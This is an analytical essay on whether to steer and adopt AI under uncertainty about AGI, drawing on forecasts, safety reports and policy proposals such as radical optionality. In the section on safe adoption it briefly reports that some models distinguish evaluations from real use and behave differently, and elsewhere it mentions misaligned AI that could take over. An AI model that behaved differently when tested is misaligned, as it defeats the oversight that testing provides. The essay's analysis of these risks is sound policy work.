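# The Case for Adopting AI Safely When Its Future Is Unknown

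## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and several companies are trying to build it. Forecasters disagree by decades about when they will succeed, and nobody can say with much confidence what would follow. Many people who accept this uncertainty still hold that work to steer AI towards good outcomes is worth doing now, and that using AI under safeguards does more good than harm in most plausible futures. The case for steering can be sound even if the case for adoption is not, and it is easy to confuse arguments for the two.

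### Seven premises and two conclusions

The case for steering runs as follows.

1. When AGI will come, and what it will do, are deeply uncertain.
2. What people do beforehand can change the outcome.
3. Some of that work must begin before the uncertainty goes away.
4. People can judge better than chance which actions help.

First conclusion: steering is worthwhile now.

The case for adoption starts again from premise 1 and needs three more.

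5. Going without AI has costs.
6. Adoption with safeguards keeps most of the benefit and limits the harm.
7. The futures in which such adoption does harm are not so likely, or so bad, as to outweigh the rest.

Second conclusion: safe adoption is a net positive.

"Deeply uncertain" is a technical phrase meaning that people cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model of how things work, or on how to value the outcomes. Roulette involves only risk, because everyone at the table accepts the odds. "Steering" means any effort to make good outcomes of AI more likely, as distinct from making AI arrive sooner, and it includes slowing AI down. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the word more narrowly in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He distinguishes steering, which is pushing civilisation towards a better path, from keeping options open, which is delaying events that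 might force it onto any path. In the premises above, "steering" covers both.

No single author appears to have originated the whole argument; writers in several fields supply its parts. The closest to a single statement is a report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In it, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues argue that waiting for experts to agree is not viable, because the disagreement may last until events settle it. They favour spending on things that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a quite different technical route, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems. Language models drafted most of the report's text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. The report supplies premises 1 and 3 and the conclusion about steering. Toby Ord, another philosopher, reaches a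 similar conclusion in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks only the bluntest responses will remain by the time the uncertainty lifts.

Premises 2 and 4 come mostly from philosophers who study how present actions shape the long-run future, including MacAskill. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues for premise 5 in the case of one adopter, the US federal government. Premise 6 draws on safety engineering. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind approaches testing and monitoring its systems and restricting access to them. Premise 7 requires weighing considerations against each other, and the result depends partly on the decision rule a person uses.

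Premise 4 could fail more easily than its modest wording suggests. Suppose someone picks helpful actions six times in ten, but each harmful action does twice as much harm as a helpful one does good. Ten actions then produce six units of good and eight of harm. So "better than chance" has to account for the size of the effects as well as their direction, and the net gain has to be worth the resources spent on steering. MacAskill expects many of his own proposals to turn out "misguided or even net-negative" on closer study. Premise 4 can still hold, because it requires only that the choices do well as a group, but there is less margin for error.

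### AGI, transformative AI and misalignment

Writers define AGI differently. The International AI Safety Report's definition, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopts, requires a system to match or beat people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues require this for most economically valuable work. Shah and colleagues plan for a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. This section's opening definition is close to the Safety Report's. It does not require the system to be able to control a robot body or to form its own goals.

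The wording matters a good deal for premise 1. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. A large part of any disagreement about "when AGI will come" may therefore be about wording.

Ord thinks the term is worth keeping anyway. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan sensibly for being inside the cloud even if they can't say exactly when they entered it. He adds that it is already getting misty. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that existing systems qualify as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but concedes that the point is debatable. Anyone who agrees with the article has to give up the part of premise 1 about timing, but can keep the part about what AGI will do.

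Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. The idea goes back to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which used the agricultural and industrial revolutions as its yardstick in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016). Open Philanthropy later complained that most people misread the definition, perhaps because it sounds like talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The definition requires much more change than an exciting decade for software would bring. Ord's examples of what would qualify are AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress, and AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned.

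AGI and transformative AI can each exist without the other. A company might build an AGI but keep it in the laboratory, where it transforms nothing. A system that can do only biology might transform medicine and farming without being general.

Ord's last example involves misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Shah and colleagues define misalignment slightly more narrowly, as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, though they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases learned in training. They distinguish it from misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm, and from mistakes, in which the system causes harm that nothing it has learned indicates. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs repair. Their fourth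 category, structural risks, covers harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

### Adoption and development

Development makes AI systems more capable, while adoption puts them to use in firms, governments and daily life. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divide the process into four parts. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models; innovation turns methods into products; adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product; and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use spreads. Adoption also comes in degrees. Vaintrob contrasts an office where individuals have AI assistants with one that has automated its procedures or rebuilt the way it makes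 decisions. Counting users can also give a misleading picture of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

The diffusion gap is the time between AI being able to do a job and AI actually doing it, and it may be long or short. Scott Alexander, who uses the term in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, measures it from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does even half of them. Sarma and colleagues point out that, because of this gap, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

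Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly from deployment. Sarma and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the day it exists, even if no one can buy it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, safeguards on adoption address most of the harm, but if Sarma and colleagues are right about even a few capabilities, those safeguards come late for the worst cases.

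A person can accept the conclusion about steering but reject the one about adoption by denying premise 7. For example, a campaigner who wants governments to slow the most advanced AI projects accepts premises 1 to 4, which her work presupposes. She might still refuse to endorse a law firm's careful plan for using AI, with trials, audits and an off switch, because the fees that it and thousands of similar firms pay for AI help fund the next, more dangerous model. The firm's plan does not address this effect, which occurs outside the firm. Vaintrob, who favours adoption by government, lists the same mechanism among its risks, since more use would probably bring more investment in development and leave society less time to prepare. The campaigner thinks this risk is large enough to reject premise 7. She may be wrong about its size, but her position is consistent.

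Others answer the question differently for different types of system. In Keep The Future Human, Anthony Aguirre opposes building full AGI and superintelligence but wants companies to keep building narrower tools, from which he expects "huge utility". For him, the conclusion about adoption holds only for those narrower tools.

### What "safe" can mean

"Safe adoption" can mean "adopt, and do it safely" or "if you adopt, do it safely." Only the first recommends adoption. Someone who thinks adoption is a mistake can still say the second, as a doctor can tell a smoker to at least stop smoking in bed. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on the evolutionary value of intelligence, makes a similar distinction between whether to build AGI at all and what people would owe to the systems if they did. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to build. People who recommend adoption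 take on a similar burden, which doesn't apply to those who only say that any adoption should be safe.

A poor definition of "safe" would undermine the claim that safe adoption is a net positive. If safe adoption means adoption that turns out well, the claim is true by definition and gives no guidance, since nobody can tell in advance which adoptions will turn out well. A regulator could also make the safeguards so strict that no system ever passes, and "safe adoption" would then mean not adopting AI at all.

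As a working definition, safe adoption means adopting AI under stated safeguards (testing, monitoring, limits on scale, and means of withdrawal). This definition is based on conduct, so people judge whether adoption is safe by what is known at the time, not by how things turn out.

Narayanan and Kapoor recount the failure of a tool for predicting sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the hospital software supplier Epic. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them because they suspect sepsis, so this input partly gave away the answer in testing.

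Suppose a hospital is considering a new system of this kind. Under the working definition, the hospital has to state its safeguards beforehand. It tests the system on its past patients' records, using only what the staff knew at the time of each prediction, which would expose an error like Epic's. It runs the system on live admissions for some weeks without showing anyone the alerts. Then it opens the system to one ward, where a small team counts missed cases and false alarms. The ward keeps its old screening routine, and a named doctor has the authority to switch the system off if missed cases exceed a limit set in advance.

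Half a year later, the laboratory changes how it reports a blood test. The system misses a patient, who dies before the monitoring team notices the drop in accuracy. The hospital still adopted the system safely. Another hospital across town adopted the same system unsafely, because it trusted the supplier's figures and switched the system on in every ward, though it had a lucky year. Defining safe adoption by its results would reverse both judgments.

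The conclusion about adoption would be false if careful adopters caused enough harm, and they do sometimes cause harm. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) relays that report's finding that tests before deployment do not always predict behaviour in use. The sepsis tool's failure was a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, a kind of failure that ordinary testing can find. Misalignment may be harder to catch. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

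One remaining loophole is that a hospital could keep "what is known at the time" small by not looking. The requirement to test mostly closes it, but the definition doesn't set how much testing is enough, so people who accept the definition will still disagree about that.

### Better than what?

"Net positive" means better than a stated alternative when all effects are counted. The phrase is meaningless without that alternative. The two alternatives that matter for the argument are holding off on adoption and adopting without safeguards. The table gives invented figures for a year's sepsis deaths at one hospital, under three assumptions about how good the AI system is.

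| Supposition | Holding off | Adopting without safeguards | Safe adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful system, dangerous if nobody checks it | 20 | 24 | 16 |
| Poor system | 20 | 30 | 23 |
| Excellent system, and the checks delay it | 20 | 12 | 15 |

With the useful system, safe adoption is better than both alternatives. With the poor system, it is better than adopting without safeguards but worse than holding off, so "if you adopt, do it safely" is sound advice, while following "adopt, and do it safely" leads to three more deaths than holding off. With the excellent system, safe adoption is better than holding off, but three more people die than would without the safeguards. The second conclusion, in full, therefore holds only if safe adoption is better than both alternatives. Someone who defends it by showing that careful adoption is better than reckless adoption must still show that it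 is better than holding off, which is probably harder.

Twenty patients also die if the hospital holds off, so holding off is not a neutral baseline either. This illustrates premise 5. The hospital also needs to specify how long it will hold off, because waiting for a larger trial to report is a different plan from holding off for good. Vaintrob warns that an institution that waits may end up adopting AI in a rush when a crisis comes.

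The table counts only the hospital's own patients. "All effects counted" also includes the nurse's hours on the monitoring team, the benefit to patients elsewhere from what this ward learns, and the licence fee that the campaigner objected to. With those included, even the useful system could be worse than holding off if the campaigner is right about where the money goes.

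## Whether to act before anyone knows when AGI will come

Someone can accept premise 1, that nobody knows when AGI will come, and still reject premise 3, that some of the work of steering has to begin before anyone knows. Waiting for better information is often sensible, but Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, that it is a mistake here.

### Broad timelines

A person's AI timelines are their forecasts of how long transformative AI will take to arrive. Debates about timelines usually have a short camp and a long camp. Ord's example from the short camp is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. His example from the long camp is the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045,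 meaning he thinks it is as likely as not to happen by then. Helen Toner has pointed out that before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI within 30 years, and that many of them now expect it in ten or twenty.

Ord argues that if well-informed people go on disagreeing, most people should spread their probabilities over many years rather than join either camp. Anyone confident in a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally able people who disagree are judging the question better, but between equals that happens about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

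One way to follow this advice is to average the experts' forecasts. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 60%, 30% and 9%. Someone with no reason to prefer any of them weights them equally and gets 33%. Repeating this for every year produces a mixture distribution. Its variance is the average of the three forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means, so it includes both each forecaster's uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Ord says one could do a lot worse than to mix three forecasts from 2023, by Erdil, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves overlapped a lot, and each rose quickly to a peak and then trailed off over decades.

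Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years.

Kokotajlo is a better test of the argument because he is known for short timelines. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely reported scenario in which a laboratory's AI systems speed up their own improvement. Ord reports Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. By American presidential term, the probabilities are 28% for the current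 term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this forecast and concluding that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen", which Ord considers a better summary than "four years".

Averaging expert forecasts has problems because the experts read each other's work, so ten who agree may amount to far fewer than ten independent opinions. Someone also has to decide who counts as an expert, and people who forecast AI for a living may have chosen that work because the subject excited them. These problems affect where the middle of the distribution should fall more than whether it should be wide. A stricter critic might say that if people can't agree on the probabilities, nobody is justified in using a single distribution, however wide. Premise 3 can survive that objection because a planner only needs to accept that the chances of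 an early date and a late one are both too large to ignore.

### The newest forecasts

Three groups have published forecasts since the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains forecasts from a panel of AI experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave theirs in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and in a later update. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast, and its figures below come from its list of AGI questions in July 2026.

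| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
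| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | "Automated Coder": a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Median mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a long adversarial Turing test, answers exam questions in many subjects, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
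| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | An easier set of tests, with no robotics | August 2028 |

The Automated Coder is a milestone on the way to AGI, for which the AI Futures Project uses the definition in Kokotajlo's other row. The project's forecasts moved slightly earlier in the later update. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government pause would not make them wrong.

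The experts' 2050 estimate applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Accounting for the chance that it doesn't, their forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and about 20% by 2039. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives.

Kokotajlo and the panel disagree about AI itself, and differences in wording can't explain the gap between their dates. Kokotajlo requires AI to match top experts, while the panel's system has to beat only a very good professional, yet his date is earlier. The panel's limit on cost and Kokotajlo's assumption of full speed might account for some years of the difference, but hardly for twenty.

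There is some evidence that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks, by the time they take a human, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was an hour and a half, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. However, software is only one kind of work, and the forecasters who rely on it most have also been changing their minds. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), three AI Futures researchers moved their dates later during 2025, and in 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved theirs earlier.

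*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds Metaculus's definition of AGI both too strict and too lax. A system might fail the robotics requirement even though it can do most remote jobs, or pass every test without being able to carry out a long project. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI.

Together, the forecasts support the part of premise 1 about timing, but they also limit it. Even the cautious panel puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at about one in five, so expert uncertainty is not a good reason to ignore the next fifteen years.

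### Picking a date, and waiting for one

One common mistake in policy, according to Ord, is to plan for whichever credible date one prefers. A minister hears that AGI might come in 2028 or in 2050, prefers 2050, and plans for that. Ord compares this minister to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, so the mayor carries on as if it will. Nobody can prove the mayor wrong in advance, but the town has no plan for an eruption. A mayor who abandoned the town for good would make the same mistake by ignoring the 80% chance that the volcano stays quiet.

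The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Ord doesn't expect that to happen until transformative AI is almost here and only blunt measures are left. He is right to worry if a measure's lead time, the time it takes to work once started, is longer than the warning people get. Suppose a government will get two years' warning of AGI and needs four years to build a team that can test advanced systems. It has to begin at least two years before the warning comes. If it only needs to issue an order that takes a month, it can wait.

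This lead-time argument supports premise 3 only for some work, which is all the premise claims. The argument would fail if forecasts narrowed early enough, because a government could then wait a few years and start once it had a clear date. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty. The project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If AGI starts to look further off, the probability spreads over more years, so a government may learn that it has more time but become less sure how much.

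Early work can also make later responses faster. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends raising awareness of the problems now, so that decision-makers need less time to catch up at crucial moments. It also recommends starting early on the design of institutions for new areas of law, such as the rights of digital beings.

### Hedging, and why slow projects still pay

If waiting is a mistake, people have to divide their effort among the possible dates for AGI's arrival. Ord recommends putting somewhat more effort into the early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then.

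A hypothetical foundation gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and an 80% chance of coming later. It thinks a given amount of work would do three times as much good in the early case, because so few people will have done any. Multiplying probability by value gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, the foundation should split its budget in proportion to those two numbers, with 43% going to preparation for early arrival. Going by probability alone, it would spend only 20% on early arrival, while spending everything on it would mean betting on an early date.

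Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting rather than hedging, though he admits he can't see everything they do. How the foundation should split its effort depends heavily on the multiplier. If work on early arrival does ten times as much good as work on late arrival, its share rises to 71%. There are two reasons to think the multiplier is large. A near future that still resembles the present is easier to plan for. Work meant for an early arrival also often remains useful if AGI comes late, while a ten-year project is worth little if AGI comes in three.

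Even so, Ord thinks people too quickly dismiss slow projects such as founding a research field, finishing a doctorate, building an organisation or rising through a government department. In 2009, he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. After 17 years it had more than 10,000 members, and by his estimate they had done thousands of times as much good as he would have alone.

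Ord's clearest example is a book, which he reckons needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If it would be worth nothing when it came too late, it has to be only 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative to be worth choosing. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of being too late is more than half, so the book would have to be more than twice as good. But Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stay with it about half the time.

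Slow projects also have to suit a changed world. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the leading companies and technical approach may be different, unemployment may be high, and the public may be far more willing to support regulation. Ord therefore advises against tailoring plans too closely to present politics or compromising one's values to please whoever is now in charge.

### Radical optionality

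Ord writes mainly for individuals and funders. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to build up the staff, information channels and legal powers to regulate well later if that becomes necessary. Their argument rests on four assumptions.

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
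2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to secure the benefits while limiting the risks.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building institutions that can provide the oversight takes years, so society can't wait until the systems exist.

The fourth is the lead-time argument again. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. Their first assumption is modest, and Bullock (2026) later assumed even less, writing that "even a small chance" of transformative AI was enough. Readers can accept this whether they trust the cautious panel or Kokotajlo.

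Many of the measures would impose only a light burden. Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. They also want governments to test models, set security standards to prevent theft, and protect employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. Their top priority is hiring. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding that the United States gives its counterpart, and they consider even Britain's funding far too low.

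Winter and Bullock also want agencies to decide which models a law covers, because agencies can revise a definition quickly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have needed another bill to correct the $100 million threshold.

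The strategy is "radical" because its proponents think governments should put almost unlimited money and effort into it, as long as innovation doesn't suffer. They say that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would justify its cost "a thousand times over", but they don't give the numbers this depends on. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working, and that if it works it cuts the risk of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is $5 billion, or five times the cost. That is still a good investment, but a 5% chance of doing equal harm would cancel the expected benefit. Premise 4, that people can tell which actions help, therefore matters for capacity-building as well.

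### Whether the benefits have to outweigh the risks

On a preview page for the essay, Winter and Bullock listed five assumptions, including that the benefits of transformative AI would likely outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance. Another preview listed only three, again including this one, and addressed readers who were optimistic about AI's value. The final essay, dated 20 April 2026, lists four assumptions, without this one, in both its introduction and its conclusion. LawAI's announcement, *Radical Optionality* (2026), repeats those four, and the summary of a podcast interview, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), also mentions four.

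The case for building government capacity holds without the dropped assumption. A government that can test a dangerous model and understand the results is at least as useful to a pessimist as to an optimist.

Holding back from heavy regulation is harder to justify without the assumption that the expected benefits of new AI systems exceed the expected harm. If the expected harm is greater, each year of light rules puts people's safety at risk to keep the government flexible. Winter and Bullock write in the final essay that nobody can determine scientifically whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so they fall back on a rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They no longer list the assumption, but a weaker version of it still supports their preference for restraint.

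They have other grounds for restraint that a pessimist could accept. Governments predict technology badly, and laws are hard to change once in place. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Restrictions in democracies might also leave the research to authoritarian states. If these points are right, heavy rules now would do little good even if AI is more dangerous than useful. Bullock concedes that someone confident that strict rules would do more good than harm can reasonably ask for them now, but says they should still prefer radical optionality to the status quo.

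The argument therefore supports the conclusion about steering, specifically the part about preparing governments. It supports the conclusion about adoption much less, because a government can prepare to regulate AI without knowing whether people should use it.

### Industry, misuse and unused powers

Radical optionality suits AI companies, which get light rules now in exchange for stricter ones that may never come. Winter and Bullock report that the companies the proposed reporting rule would cover didn't object to its basic idea, and that some leading companies have asked for audits. They would say that a measure can suit both companies and the public. They also don't rely on the companies' goodwill. They want better liability law, so that developers have more reason to avoid causing harm, and they think attempts to restrain companies through clever corporate structures have failed.

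The objection is stronger as a point about timing. A government can hold back from regulating by doing nothing, but it has to pass laws and spend money to build capacity, and the American record on that is poor. The federal government abandoned the reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A Senate bill to set up federal testing of AI systems never had a serious chance of passing. The United States could easily end up holding back from regulation, the half of the strategy that the companies like, without building the capacity.

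Governments might also misuse what they build. Winter and Bullock therefore leave wider emergency powers off their list. They point to a dispute in which, as they see it, the US Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They admit that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency, and that the problem has no solution. Their preferred tools, such as staff, tests and information, give officials fewer ways to punish anyone, but also fewer ways to stop a dangerous project. The lead-time argument applies to legal powers too, because if stronger ones turn out to be necessary, Congress will have to pass them late and in a hurry. In 2023 it passed only 27 bills that became law.

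If AI progress stalls, most of the new capacity will go unused, and taxpayers will have lost some money. It would be much worse for a government to need its powers and never agree that it was time to use them. Winter and Bullock suggest if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI Action Plan, describes something similar in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*. He opposed SB 1047 but said publicly that he would change his mind if AI could reflect on its reasoning, catch its mistakes and backtrack. A few weeks after OpenAI released o1, he decided that it met this condition, and a year later he supported the bill's successor, SB 53. Ball only had to persuade himself, whereas a legislature would have to agree on the trigger in advance and then on whether it had occurred, probably while companies lobbied it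 to say no.

### If AGI comes soon, or much later than expected

The lead-time argument also creates a problem for radical optionality. If capacity takes years to build, a government that began in 2026 might have only half of it by 2028, and Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AGI will arrive before the current presidential term ends. Winter and Bullock reply that a partly prepared government would still do better than an unprepared one. They accept that substantive regulation may become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They also argue that stricter measures, such as an international ban on frontier development, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

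That last reply may not hold for long, because politics can change quickly after a frightening event. Delay may not make good law easier to pass either. A reader of Ball's essay pointed out that Ball expects the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist, so people may lose the chance to enact wise policies before they know which ones are wise. Anyone who takes a 28% chance seriously also has good reason to want some measures with short lead times, such as a tested procedure for halting a training run. This adds to the case for capacity, although such measures require stronger powers than Winter and Bullock list.

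In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht argues that a good deal of early work has been wasted because specific policy ideas for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) have mostly turned out not to apply. He thinks useful proposals will become possible only after AGI is in wide use, when people can see more of what comes next and politicians are ready to listen. But by then AGI may have disrupted politics through lost jobs, international conflict and governments that can't keep up. He would rather protect the ability to make good policy, for example by working with unions and political parties on employment before the issue becomes partisan.

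Leicht's objection is a reason not to write detailed rules early, which Winter and Bullock also oppose. It is compatible with premise 3, since he too wants work to begin now. But his advice depends on a substantial gap between AGI and superintelligence, and he says it doesn't suit people who expect a rapid jump from one to the other. They have to do some of their detailed planning in advance and accept that much of it will be useless.

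Acting on short timelines can also do harm if they are wrong. Someone who abandons a doctorate because they expect AGI in three years still loses the doctorate if AGI takes thirty. Ord is especially worried about credibility. Most people who hear a named year treat it as a deadline, and when it passes they stop trusting whoever named it. He expects some of this to happen in 2027 because of the scenario "AI 2027", although its writers meant the date as an illustration and Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved later by the time they were writing it. The AI Futures Project now estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. That is fairly good for a forecast, but people who remember only the title will probably consider it a failure.

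A wrong forecast of when AGI will arrive does much more harm to some measures than to others. A government that hires AI experts in 2026 can still use them in 2040 if it keeps paying them and they keep up with the field. A campaign that tells the public to expect AGI by 2028 loses much of its audience in 2029 if AGI has not arrived, and people may be less willing to listen later, when the danger could be closer.

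## Whether we can tell which actions help

A government that accepts the case for starting early could still choose an action that makes matters worse. Premise 2, that what people do beforehand can change the outcome, is fairly easy to defend. Premise 4, that people can judge better than chance which actions help, is the weakest part of the case for steering. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make this judgment about actions whose effects extend far into the future.

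### Size and sign

The usual argument for steering uses expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. If a good outcome would be better than a bad one by V, and an action raises the probability of the good outcome by d, then the action is worth d × V. For example, if a catastrophe would kill all of the about 8 billion people alive, an action that made it one percentage point less likely would save 80 million lives in expectation.

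Nobody knows d precisely. The action might lower the risk by a full percentage point, or by only a hundredth of a point, in which case the expected gain is 800,000 lives. Every value in that range is positive, so the action is worth taking as long as it costs less than 800,000 lives are worth. A person can therefore misjudge the benefit by a factor of a hundred and still be right to act. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about V.

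Uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms is a bigger problem. Suppose an action has probability p of raising the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, and otherwise lowers it by one. The expected change, in points, is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If p is 0.6, the expected gain is 0.2 points, or 16 million lives. But if the evidence is too thin to support a single number, and any p from 0.45 to 0.75 is reasonable, the expected effect ranges from −0.1 to +0.5 points, or from 8 million lives lost to 40 million saved. We then can't tell whether the action helps. Higher stakes don't resolve this, because if V were ten times as large, both ends of the range would be ten times further from zero.

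Not knowing whether acting is better than not acting is different from knowing that they are equally good. If they were equally good, any improvement to the action would make acting better. But improving this action by 0.05 points gives a range of −0.05 to +0.55, so we still can't tell whether acting is better.

The harm may also be larger or smaller than the gain. If an action gains g when it helps and loses h when it backfires, it is worth taking only if the probability p that it helps is above h / (g + h). That threshold is one half when g and h are equal. It is two thirds when the harm is twice the gain, so being right six times in ten is not enough in that case.

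In a Forethought essay, MacAskill warns that many of his own proposals may prove net-negative, so it is uncertain whether they would help, as well as how much. He says that he has not vetted the ideas deeply and that the next step is often more research. Some of them conflict. He wants to slow the intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems would rapidly speed up AI progress, but he also suggests that democracies could accelerate their own AI development by removing unnecessary regulation, to keep autocracies from dominating. A democratic lead might leave room to pause at the crucial moment, or it might provoke rivals into racing. MacAskill notes that many of these measures could feed an arms race, and that plans relying on a single leader carry a strong risk of putting one extremely powerful entity in charge. An adviser estimating p for "help the democracies get ahead" would find it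 hard to defend 0.6 over 0.45.

### Lenman's objection

According to the priest Max Tremmel, Johann Kühberger said that as a boy he had rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Andreas Mogensen (2019) retells the story in *Maximal cluelessness* to show how a plainly good deed can have terrible consequences. He adds that the same consequences follow from every trivial decision that determined whether Kühberger carried out the rescue, including his parents' decision to conceive him.

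On this view, premise 2 is true of almost everything anyone does. Steering requires a little more, because people must be able to find actions that affect AI in particular. Such actions seem to exist. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and MacAskill expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. Premise 4 concerns what they should do with that power.

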